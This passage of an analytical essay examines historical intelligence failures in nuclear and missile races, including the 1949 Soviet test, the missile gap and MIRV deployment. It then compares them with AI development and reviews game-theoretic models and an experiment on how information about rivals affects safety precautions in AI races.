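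Only one scientist left Los Alamos over the finding. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team, had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb. The Americans were taking so long that he had already begun to doubt the Germans could be ahead, but he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut", as he recalls in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009). When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

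*Rotblat Account* also gives the reasons Rotblat's colleagues stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use it. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so he could not argue his case to them.

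Einstein also had second thoughts. According to Time, *Newsweek* quoted him in 1947 as saying that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would never have lifted a finger." But no intelligence service could have told him in 1939 that they would fail, because the Germans had not yet decided what to do.

Fear of a Nazi bomb in 1942 sped up the bomb project. Later evidence that the fear was mistaken reassured Eisenhower but did not change the project. This does not make the original decision a mistake, since by the threshold for acting, even a small chance of a Nazi monopoly on the bomb justified a large programme. The weakness was that nobody had settled in advance what evidence would be enough to stop the programme, and by the time the evidence came, the people in charge had other reasons to continue.

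### The Soviet test of 1949

After the war, American analysts tried to estimate when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, and Burr (2009), in an edited collection of declassified documents, trace their estimates.

| Date of the estimate | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
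| July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |
| 20 September 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |
| *Actual test* | *29 August 1949* |

The last of these estimates appeared three weeks after the test. Steury observes that three years of analysis had made the forecast more precise but less accurate.

The analysts' main mistake was about the Soviet uranium supply. Pre-war geological surveys had found little rich ore in the Soviet Union. The American and British governments had taken control of supplies elsewhere and restricted exports of equipment, and the analysts assumed that these measures were working. In January 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping out 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Such calcium is used to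 extract uranium metal from ore, and that amount could have produced perhaps 60 tons of uranium a month.

In June 1947 the analysts worked out that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors. They judged that Soviet ore reserves could not support a project of that size, so they concluded that it was going badly. But the Soviets were mining usable low-grade ore in the Urals. The Soviets also knew that a bomb could work because the Americans had exploded one, and Burr writes that Soviet spies had saved them a year or two.

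Houghton adds an institutional cause: the United States had broken up the organisation that had watched Germany, and rebuilt it without urgency because everyone thought there was plenty of time. The poor intelligence led to reassuring estimates, which gave nobody a reason to improve the intelligence.

The air force did much better at detecting the test than the analysts had at predicting it. In September 1947 the army had told its air arm to build a detection system, and by the spring of 1949 an interim version was working. On 3 September a weather aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska with filters to catch radioactive dust, and technicians found traces on them. This was the system's 112th alert, and earthquakes and other natural events had caused the previous 111. More flights followed, and Britain sent up aircraft north of Scotland. The navy examined rainwater it had been secretly collecting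 in Alaska and Washington. A private laboratory analysed the dust, and meteorologists traced the air mass back to a test in the last days of August. President Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it happened.

The monitors would have detected the Soviet test whenever it happened, provided the system was running, but it had been running for only a few months. If the Soviets had tested in 1948, the Americans might well have missed it. The Americans' expectation of a Soviet bomb in 1953 had not sped up work on the system.

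Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told Congress that the agency's prediction of the first Soviet atomic test had been off by only a few months. A senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate". The test came ten months before the earliest date in the estimates, mid-1950, and almost four years before the date the analysts thought most likely.

Truman took four months to decide how to respond. Some scientists at Los Alamos, especially Edward Teller, wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman apparently first heard of the idea early in October. Later that month, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* reports that three of the five commissioners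 agreed with them. The advisers thought a weapon able to destroy a great city had no real military value and would start a catastrophic arms race.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the Soviets would build the hydrogen bomb whatever the Americans did, so the United States should build it first. On 31 January 1950 Truman sided with them. In his public statement, reprinted in Defense & Aerospace Report's *President Truman Directs US to Develop Hydrogen Bomb* (2017), he ordered the commission to keep developing every kind of atomic weapon and named the hydrogen bomb as one of them.

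The two governments seem to have begun high-priority work on the hydrogen bomb at about the same time, around the beginning of 1950. The New York Review of Books finds no evidence that Stalin hesitated. That supports the Joint Chiefs' forecast and makes it unlikely that American restraint alone would have prevented a Soviet hydrogen bomb. It is less clear that the United States had to hurry. The United States tested its first thermonuclear device in November 1952, 33 months after Truman's decision, and the Soviet Union tested one nine months later, in August 1953. But the Soviet device had about a twenty-fifth of the power of the American one, and the Soviets did not test a design of comparable type until November 1955, which would put the United States three years ahead.

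In April 1950 Truman's advisers also produced NSC 68, a report that called for massive military spending, partly because of the Soviet bomb. Stalin had wanted secrecy to avoid provoking such an acceleration. He was probably stunned when Truman revealed the test, because he did not know that the Americans could detect it.

Here too, warning led to acceleration. The surprise did less harm than it seemed to, because the Soviet Union took years to go from a test to an arsenal. Burr notes that it had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. American air force intelligence overestimated this progress. In October 1949, having just been told that the bomb was years away, it judged that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States.

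### The missile gap, 1957–1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the R-7, and in October used the same kind of rocket to launch the Sputnik satellite. A committee that President Eisenhower had asked to study civil defence warned him in November that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. American intelligence expected a large Soviet force within a few years, and politicians and journalists began to speak of a "missile gap".

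The declassified National Intelligence Estimates, which set out the joint view of the American agencies, show how the forecast shrank.

| Date of the estimate | Size of the Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| 1958 | About 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers already in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

Even the last figure was too high. The Soviets had four operational launch pads for the R-7 in the north of the country and a couple more at their test site. The United States by then had several dozen ICBMs, as well as missiles on submarines, so the gap was in America's favour.

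The early forecasts were estimates of what Soviet factories could make, since analysts had not seen what the Soviet armed forces had deployed. The R-7 was enormous and slow to fuel, and each one needed a huge launch pad, so the Soviet leadership decided to build very few and wait for a better missile. Analysts who had correctly judged what Soviet industry could do had no way of knowing about that decision. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made matters worse by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

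American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a large missile force. They had left much of the country unphotographed, so the missiles could have been somewhere else. Groves had the same difficulty with the British reports of 1943. The flights ended in May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2. In August 1960 an American aircraft recovered the first film from a Corona reconnaissance satellite. That one mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. It took another year of missions to photograph the likely sites well enough to rule out a large force, so the correction came almost four years after Sputnik.

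The estimates also differed according to each service's interests. In June 1961 the air force, which would operate most of the American missiles, believed the Soviets had more launchers than the CIA estimated. The army and navy correctly thought there were only a few.

The United States had responded before the satellite evidence came in. Eisenhower doubted the gap and turned down much of what his advisers wanted, but he still sped up the missile programmes and sent medium-range missiles to Britain, Italy and Turkey. He also dispersed the bombers to more bases and kept about a third of them ready to take off within 15 minutes. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, but the next month Kennedy asked Congress for money to build missile submarines faster and to double the capacity for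 producing Minuteman, a new ICBM that could be kept ready to fire in an underground silo.

These steps differed greatly in cost and in how easily they could be reversed if the alarm was false. Dispersing the bombers was fairly cheap and reversible, and it gave some protection against any surprise attack, including one by bombers. A missile programme was much harder to reverse once it had factories, workers and support in Congress. The United States ended up with 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines carrying another 656 missiles.

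It is hard to say how much of that force was due to the false alarm, because McNamara settled on 1,000 after he knew that the gap did not exist, and he was also holding off air force leaders who wanted far more. In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, he explained that the Soviets had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many. He had no proof that they wouldn't, so he expanded the American force as insurance. He said that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal, and that his decision must have affected what the Soviets planned next.

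That last claim is plausible. In October 1961 the Kennedy administration announced that the United States was well ahead, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff. A year later he put medium-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. The Soviets then built silos rapidly, and by about 1970 they had more ICBMs than the Americans.

The warning led the United States to speed up its missile build-up against a Soviet force that did not exist. The later correction reassured Washington, which probably helped Kennedy in the crises over Berlin and Cuba. But it came too late to prevent the build-up, and few people in Washington tried to use it for that purpose.

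### Soviet missile defences and American multiple warheads

In the early 1960s American satellites photographed what looked like Soviet preparations for missile defence. The first were launch sites near Leningrad, followed by a chain of sites across the north-west that analysts called the Tallinn line, and then a ring of large radars and launchers around Moscow. On the most worrying interpretation, these were the beginnings of a nationwide anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. If such a system worked, the Americans could no longer be sure of retaliating after a Soviet attack.

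Very little of this system existed. The Soviets abandoned the Leningrad sites. The Tallinn line was for shooting down aircraft, as most American analysts had concluded by the late 1960s. Only Moscow had real missile defences, and the Soviets cut them back to 64 launchers.

The United States responded with the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. If each interceptor can destroy only one warhead, 22 missiles with three warheads each are enough to overwhelm a defender with 64 interceptors. During the 1970s the United States put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles. The total was roughly 6,600 warheads, about a hundred for every Soviet interceptor.

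McNamara's San Francisco speech contains the best-known explanation of how such a mismatch arises. A new weapon takes years to develop and deploy, so planners must decide today what to have ready in, say, seven years, and compare it with what the rival could have by then. Since nobody knows what the rival will choose, cautious planners prepare for the worst plausible case. The rival's planners face the same delays, see the new weapon coming and also prepare for the worst. Each side ends up reacting to what the other might do, which McNamara called the action-reaction phenomenon. In the same speech, he announced that the United States would build a limited missile defence of its own.

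The argument depends on whether a government can respond before its rival finishes building. Suppose the rival needs six years to complete a nationwide defence after the first visible digging, and a new warhead takes seven years from approval to a useful force. A government that waits to see the digging will be exposed for at least a year, so it has to approve the warhead now, against a defence that the rival may never build. But if it has already developed and tested the warhead and needs only three years to deploy it, it can wait for the digging and still have three years to spare. Developing the warhead in advance therefore removes the need to plan for the worst, if it shortens the response enough.

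By 1968 the United States was close to that position. It flew its first MIRV tests in August of that year and put the first Minuteman missiles with MIRVs into service in June 1970, less than two years later. Deploying hundreds more would have taken several years. The Soviets started work on Moscow's defences in the early 1960s and had not finished by the end of the decade. To defend the whole country they would have needed many more large radars, which take years to build and are easy to photograph from satellites. It looks as if the United States could have finished developing MIRV, kept it in reserve and deployed it only when a national defence began to appear. Critics of the programme argued for something like this at the time, and in April 1970, two months before deployment began, the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both sides to suspend new deployments.

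This was partly because satellites showed the construction but not its purpose. Analysts could count the launchers on the Tallinn line, but no photograph showed the electronics that determined whether its interceptors could hit a warhead. Some officials also feared that the Soviets could upgrade an anti-aircraft network into a missile defence fairly quickly. That would have shortened the six years in the example, leaving less time to wait.

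MIRV also had supporters who cared little about Soviet defences. The air force wanted more warheads because it had a long list of targets. McNamara liked MIRV because it let him answer the air force's requests without buying more missiles. Engineers had already solved much of the technical problem by launching several satellites from one rocket. Evidence that undermined one reason for the programme therefore could not have stopped it by itself. The ABM Treaty of 1972 removed the original justification almost completely by limiting each side to 200 interceptors, and later to 100, but the United States went on installing MIRVs.

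The Soviets tested their own MIRVs in 1973 and put them on larger missiles, which could carry more warheads. By the end of the decade American officials worried that these missiles could destroy the Minuteman silos in a first strike. Henry Kissinger, who had been President Nixon's national security adviser when the United States began deploying MIRVs, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

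Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist and Roberta Wohlstetter's husband, disputed McNamara's account of the arms race. He reviewed the Pentagon's published forecasts from the 1960s and argued in 1974 that they had usually underestimated future Soviet missile numbers. If American planners had always prepared for the worst, their forecasts should have been too high. The missile gap may partly explain the low forecasts, because analysts who had been embarrassed by predicting too many missiles were slow to believe in the real build-up that followed. Governments thus tend to plan for the worst, especially when a rival's defence might make their own weapons useless, but not all their estimates follow this pattern.

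In this last case, the warning gave the United States several years, which it used to deploy a weapon even though the same photographs suggested it could have delayed deployment.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear and missile programmes needed conspicuous hardware, and that hardware made up most of the capability. Once satellites had photographed the likely sites and found a handful of launch pads, analysts had nearly settled how many ICBMs the Soviets could fire. A photograph of a data centre shows much less about a rival's AI progress, because the same building can train a new model or serve customers.

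This makes reassurance harder to get. The Manhattan Project's size helped persuade its leaders that Germany was far behind, because they knew by 1944 how much industry a bomb required and how hard it would be to hide. An AI company cannot judge a rival so confidently from its own costs when the cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling. It also has no good equivalent of the absence of German factories as evidence, because a laboratory that has given up a dangerous line of research may look the same from outside as one that is pursuing it.

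Nuclear weapons were also slow to deploy. The 25 days it took to detect and announce the first Soviet test mattered little, because the Soviets needed years to turn one bomb into an arsenal. But a company with enough chips can use a newly trained model on thousands of tasks within days. A 25-day delay in detection could then use up most of the warning time, and if a rival's first success is detected only afterward, as in 1949, its effects may already have begun.

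Spies helped the Soviets design their first bomb, but the Soviets still had to mine uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. A thief who copies an AI model's weights has the finished product and needs only the chips to run it. A leading AI laboratory's progress also speeds up its followers, whereas American hydrogen bombs did not speed up the Soviets, or at least not nearly as much.

An AI company has less need than McNamara's planners did to act on a forecast of what a rival might have years from now. The planners had to act early because their weapons took most of a decade to build, whereas a company can withhold a release, tighten access or add a safeguard in days or weeks. The planners' problem remains for anything that involves construction. A government that wants another chip factory or several gigawatts of electricity has to decide years ahead, and will be tempted to plan against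 the largest programme that its rival could plausibly build.

Mistakes may also be easier to undo in AI than in the missile race. Chips bought in a panic can still be used to serve paying customers, whereas the 1,000 Minuteman missiles on alert had no civilian use. But a company that skips its safety tests because of a false alarm and publishes the model's weights cannot undo the release.

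## Does knowing more about a rival make a race safer?

American officials overestimated the German bomb, the Soviet missile force and Soviet missile defences, and each time they built more than they needed. Better information about the rival might have prevented this. In an early formal model of an AI race, however, disaster becomes more likely as the teams learn more about one another, and even as they learn more about themselves (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013, *Racing to the Precipice*).

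### Why close races are dangerous

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed *capability*, which stands for its skill and resources, and chooses a level of *safety* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

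A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team receives 0 after a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team receives 1 minus the *enmity* between them. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of safety levels from which no team would gain by changing only its own.

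Suppose there are two teams and each knows both capabilities. The leader would like to be as safe as it can without losing, and its limit is the point at which the follower finds it worthwhile to overtake. Call the leader's safety *s*, its lead in capability *d* and the enmity *e*. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The follower therefore overtakes when

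*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or, rearranged, when *s* > *d*/*e*

The leader can choose a safety level up to *d*/*e* without provoking this. If *d*/*e* is more than 1, it takes every precaution, so its safety is

min(1, lead / enmity)

For example, suppose the capabilities are 1.0 and 0.6 and the enmity is 0.8. The lead is 0.4, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. To win, the follower would have to cut its safety below 0.1, which would gain it nothing because letting the leader win is already worth (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1 to it. If the leader had chosen 0.6 instead, the follower could have won with a safety level just under 0.2, which is better for it than the 0.12 it would get by letting the leader win. With a lead of 0.8, the leader would take every precaution, while with a lead of 0.08, its safety level would be 0.1 and the chance of disaster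 90 percent.

When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. With two teams, each sets its safety at its capability divided by (1 + *e*), again up to a maximum of 1. Skimping on safety hurts a team only when it would have won anyway. A weak team would seldom have won, so it loses little by taking risks. A team that doesn't know whether it is weak or strong has to assume an even chance of winning, so it is more careful.

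The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum called the *spread*. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. At a spread of 1, the two teams' capabilities never differ by more than 1, but at a spread of 3 they do in 44 percent of races.

| Enmity | Spread | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
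|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

At a capability spread of 3, the danger is roughly twice as high when teams know both capabilities as when each knows only its own. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only against another weak team. If they know both, the winner takes risks whenever the other team is close behind. As the spread grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close in capability.

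The third row shows the opposite. The paper's abstract says that danger increases the more the teams know, but its detailed results include an exception. When enmity is low and the spread is small, it is safer for the teams to know both capabilities than only their own. Complete ignorance is the only condition that is never more dangerous than the others. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were effectively in that position in 2013, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would succeed. That is much less true of a company that can compare its models with its rivals' on dozens of benchmarks.

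### When luck can decide the race

In models that assume the highest score always wins, close races are especially dangerous because even the smallest cut in safety can turn a loser into a winner. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces that assumption and reaches a different conclusion.

Their model has two states and the same payoffs. A state's expected payoff is its own safety times its chance of winning, plus (1 − *e*) times its rival's safety times the rival's chance of winning. Each state's performance is its capability less its safety, as before. But the state with the higher performance is now only more likely to win. If one state's performance is *k*₁ and the other's is *k*₂, the first wins with probability

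1 / (1 + e^−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))

where the e in this formula is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. CAISI uses the same kind of curve to relate a model's capability to its chance of solving a task. The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose performance is better by 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 percent if it is 6, and 98 percent if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins and the 2013 model returns.

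Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three conditions. Under *unknown* information, neither state knows any capability. Under *private* information, each knows its own, and under *public* information, each knows both. In the public condition, there is a simple formula for two equally capable states, which follows from setting the gain from a little more safety equal to the loss: each chooses a safety level of 2/(*m* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1. Unequal states need a numerical solution. With an enmity of 0.9, the chances of disaster are:

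| Decisiveness | Equal capabilities | Leader ahead by 0.5 | Leader ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 17% | 9% |
| 6 | 63% | 46% | 10% |
| 20 | 89% | 54% | 4% |

Public information therefore has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little chance and the leader can be careful and still probably win, while states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. The second effect grows rapidly with decisiveness, as the column for equal capabilities shows. But with a lead of 1, the risk is lowest in the most decisive race, because the careful leader is then almost sure to win.

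Which effect is larger on average depends on *m*, the decisiveness of the race. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and a spread of 1.44, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Under public information, the race is most dangerous when two states are level, because an extra bit of performance then changes the odds most. Making the race less decisive removes much of the temptation to trade safety for performance in those cases. Under private information, much of the danger comes from weak states, which become careful more slowly as luck matters more.

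In a highly decisive race, the harm from public information depends on the spread. In the limit where the better performer always wins, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49.5 percent for both public and private information at the plotted values, so openness does almost no harm. With a spread of 3 and the same enmity, the risk is 27 percent with public information and 13 percent with private information. A policymaker who knows that a race is decisive would therefore also need to know the spread to judge how much secrecy would reduce the risk.

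At every level of decisiveness, the race remains at least as safe under unknown information as under private information. The risk rises in all three information conditions if the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, for instance because both states run dangerous tests during the race. Each state's safety then depends partly on its rival's precautions, and each takes fewer of its own.

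Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and rises as that becomes clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942, American officials could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and secrecy and spending had increased. On this view, rivals should share information about their capabilities early in a race but may do better to keep it private near the end.

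That is hard advice to follow, since no one has measured how decisive the AI race is. Believing that the race is decisive is also dangerous. If two equal states with an enmity of 0.9 believe that *m* is 20 when it is really 3, they choose a safety level of 0.11 instead of 0.74. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress may add to the risk.

Their historical cases support the model unevenly. The space race fits the prediction for close rivals under public information. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly, Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later. South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons in secret, did not set off a race. Both readings are plausible, but a state's decision to speed up is only indirect evidence that it became less safe.

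The missile gap fits the model less well. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States built up its missiles because it privately believed it was behind, and that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But the model predicts that a laggard will compete less once both sides know how far behind it is, whereas the Soviets built faster after the Americans exposed Soviet weakness in 1961. The model could not have produced this result because it fixes each state's capability at the start, so a state that learns it is behind can take fewer precautions but can't build more factories.

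*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that unfolds over time. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it finds that a larger performance gap makes the race safer when enmity between the rivals is low but more dangerous when it is high. If that is right, telling two bitter enemies that they are far apart may not calm them.

### When news of a rival's behaviour arrives late

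A company that would slow down if its rival did needs to know the rival's capability, and it also needs to see the rival's actions early enough to respond. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh wrote two papers about this in the summer and autumn of 2026.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until they decide to stop, after which they cannot start again. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Pushing the technology further risks a disaster that ends all profits. Stopping avoids further risk and lets the firms keep earning from what they have already built.

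Once the risk is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if the other does. If they see each other's decisions immediately, a firm can stop knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm then develops the technology beyond a certain level.

When news is delayed, the firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and the danger of disaster continues in the meantime. If the average delay is long enough, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium for both firms, although equilibria in which they stop also exist. If the delay is short enough, both firms always stop, and their expected overshoot of the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

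Firms can be years late in noticing that a rival has stopped racing without the delay causing endless racing. If the unit of time is a year, firms in one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples discount future profits at 10 percent a year and face a 63 percent chance of disaster in each year of racing. Endless racing becomes an equilibrium only if they take more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. No plausible delay in the AI industry is that long. The example suggests that slow news alone may be a weak explanation for a race between firms that trust each other to be rational, though it is not a forecast.

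Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm fears that its rival may be reckless and never stop. If trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, faster news can make things worse. Both firms may be willing to stop at the same moment, but each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Faster news reduces the downside of waiting for that confirmation, but if both firms wait, neither stops.

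In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 28 months on average, the firms can still stop together. If it takes between about seven and 28 months, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival would follow soon enough. So a monitoring scheme would do harm if it cut the delay from three years to one, but would help if it cut the delay to three months.

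A firm that sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop is very distrustful, however. If each firm thinks that chance is 50 percent, and news takes a year on average, the chance that two willing firms race forever is below 2 percent under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas. In this example, faster news has its perverse effect only when firms are almost sure their rival is reckless.

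Their other paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms speed up and slow down at any time, which is closer to what AI companies do. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI can at full speed. Disaster becomes possible once the best AI gets ahead of safety research. Two firms *pace* if both advance only as fast as safety research does. If either sees the other go faster, it can respond by racing, and the threat of that may be enough to keep both pacing.

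A lag between internal and public capability weakens this threat. If a firm's models stay hidden for a time *L* before deployment, it can race for that long before its rival notices. Suppose a firm that does safety research advances at a fraction *g* of full speed. By the time the rival finds out, the racing firm has gained a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*), measured in time at full speed. If *g* is one half, four months of secrecy give a two-month lead. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap by only matching the leader's speed.

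Whether this temptation prevents pacing depends on how risky racing is. At low risk, firms race even if the lag is very short. At high risk, they can sustain pacing however long the lag is, because neither wants to get ahead of safety research, even in secret. At intermediate risk, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough.

That longest lag depends heavily on the risk of disaster. Suppose a firm's profits grow 50 percent a year when it races and shrink 25 percent a year when its rival does, firms discount the future at 30 percent a year, and safety research advances at half speed. If getting ahead of safety research brings disaster at a rate of 13 percent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's condition allows a lag of slightly under three months. At 18 percent, it allows almost three years. A four-month lag, like the one before o3's release, would rule out pacing in the first case but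 not in the second. Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI disaster to within five percentage points.

The model probably understates how tempting secrecy is, because in it a hidden AI earns nothing until it is deployed. A real company could use a hidden AI to speed up its own research from the first day. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through outside evaluators who work inside the company.

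*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* reaches a different conclusion from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) because it lets firms respond to what they learn. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts it to take risks. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each firm also knows that speeding up would be noticed by its rival. Information about a rival's current behaviour can therefore restrain both firms in a way that information about its capability can't.

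### What people do when they fall behind

All of these models assume that the players calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They analysed choices by 338 people recruited online and matched in 172 pairs. Each participant played one of two companies in a technology race.

In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned them more money immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent,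 depending on the treatment.

Both hypotheses the researchers registered in advance failed. Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory search for patterns after these tests had failed.

When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 34 percent (a coefficient of −0.296 per step ahead, *p* = 0.048). A player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have a 57 percent chance when one step behind. The result is fragile, as it loses statistical significance when the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being behind was estimated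 to lower the odds of an Unsafe choice.

The opponent's last move was a better predictor. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it (coefficients of 0.607 and 0.640, with *p* = 0.002 and 0.001). This supports Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a firm which sees its rival race will race too. The researchers caution that this result does not show that one player's choice caused the other's, because both depend on what happened earlier in the game.

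Both players could always see each other's positions and past choices, so the experiment can't show whether less information would have made them safer. It also can't fairly test the prediction that a player far behind competes less hard, because only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. A player with no hope of catching up could choose Unsafe at no risk and earn more by doing so. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that in the 2013 model a disaster hurts all firms equally, which gives even a firm with no hope of winning a reason to want the race to end safely.

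The experiment is therefore a better guide to accidents that mainly hurt the company responsible, such as a failed product launch. A company that has fallen behind may well take more risks of this kind when it learns how far behind it is.

### What the models leave out

The models of capability assume that what a team believes about its rival is correct. The missile gap shows how much can go wrong when it isn't, and the formula from *Racing to the Precipice* shows why the direction of the mistake matters. With enmity again at 0.8, a leader that is ahead by 0.6 but believes its lead is only 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.125 instead of 0.75. This raises the chance of disaster from 25 percent to 87.5 percent, even though the leader would have won easily without the added risk.

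Now suppose the leader believes it is ahead by 0.6 when its lead is really 0.1. It chooses a safety level of 0.75, and a follower that knows the real lead overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.65. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster is about 35 percent, compared with 87.5 percent if the leader had known its real lead. The leader's expected payoff is also slightly higher, at 0.13 instead of 0.125, because disaster is so much less likely. This result depends on the chosen numbers and on the follower cutting its safety no further than it must. Still, it suggests that when intelligence agencies exaggerate a rival's progress to be on the safe side, they may create more danger than if they underestimated it.

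Neither capability model covers the case where only one team knows its rival's capability, which is the usual goal of spying. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave espionage to future research. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas allow a rough calculation if the uninformed team doesn't suspect that its rival knows more and follows the rule for a team that knows only its own capability. The two teams from the first example, with capabilities of 1.0 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.8, can illustrate this.

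| Who knows both capabilities | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team | Leader | 0.56 | 44% |
| Both teams | Leader | 0.50 | 50% |
| Only the leader | Leader | 0.73 | 27% |
| Only the follower | Follower | 0.16 | 84% |

A leader that knows its rival's progress can see exactly how careful it can be and still win, while a follower that learns the leader is within reach takes a large risk to overtake it. In this example, who learns about the rival matters more than how much the two teams know between them. A government that finds out in secret that it is comfortably ahead can be more careful. If it announces the finding, it gives up much of that benefit, because its rival then learns the size of the gap.

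The result depends on the leader using its advantage to improve safety, as the model assumes. A company that learned it was ahead might use that advantage to develop new products instead. A follower that suspected the leader was watching would also change its choice, so the benefit of secret knowledge would probably shrink.

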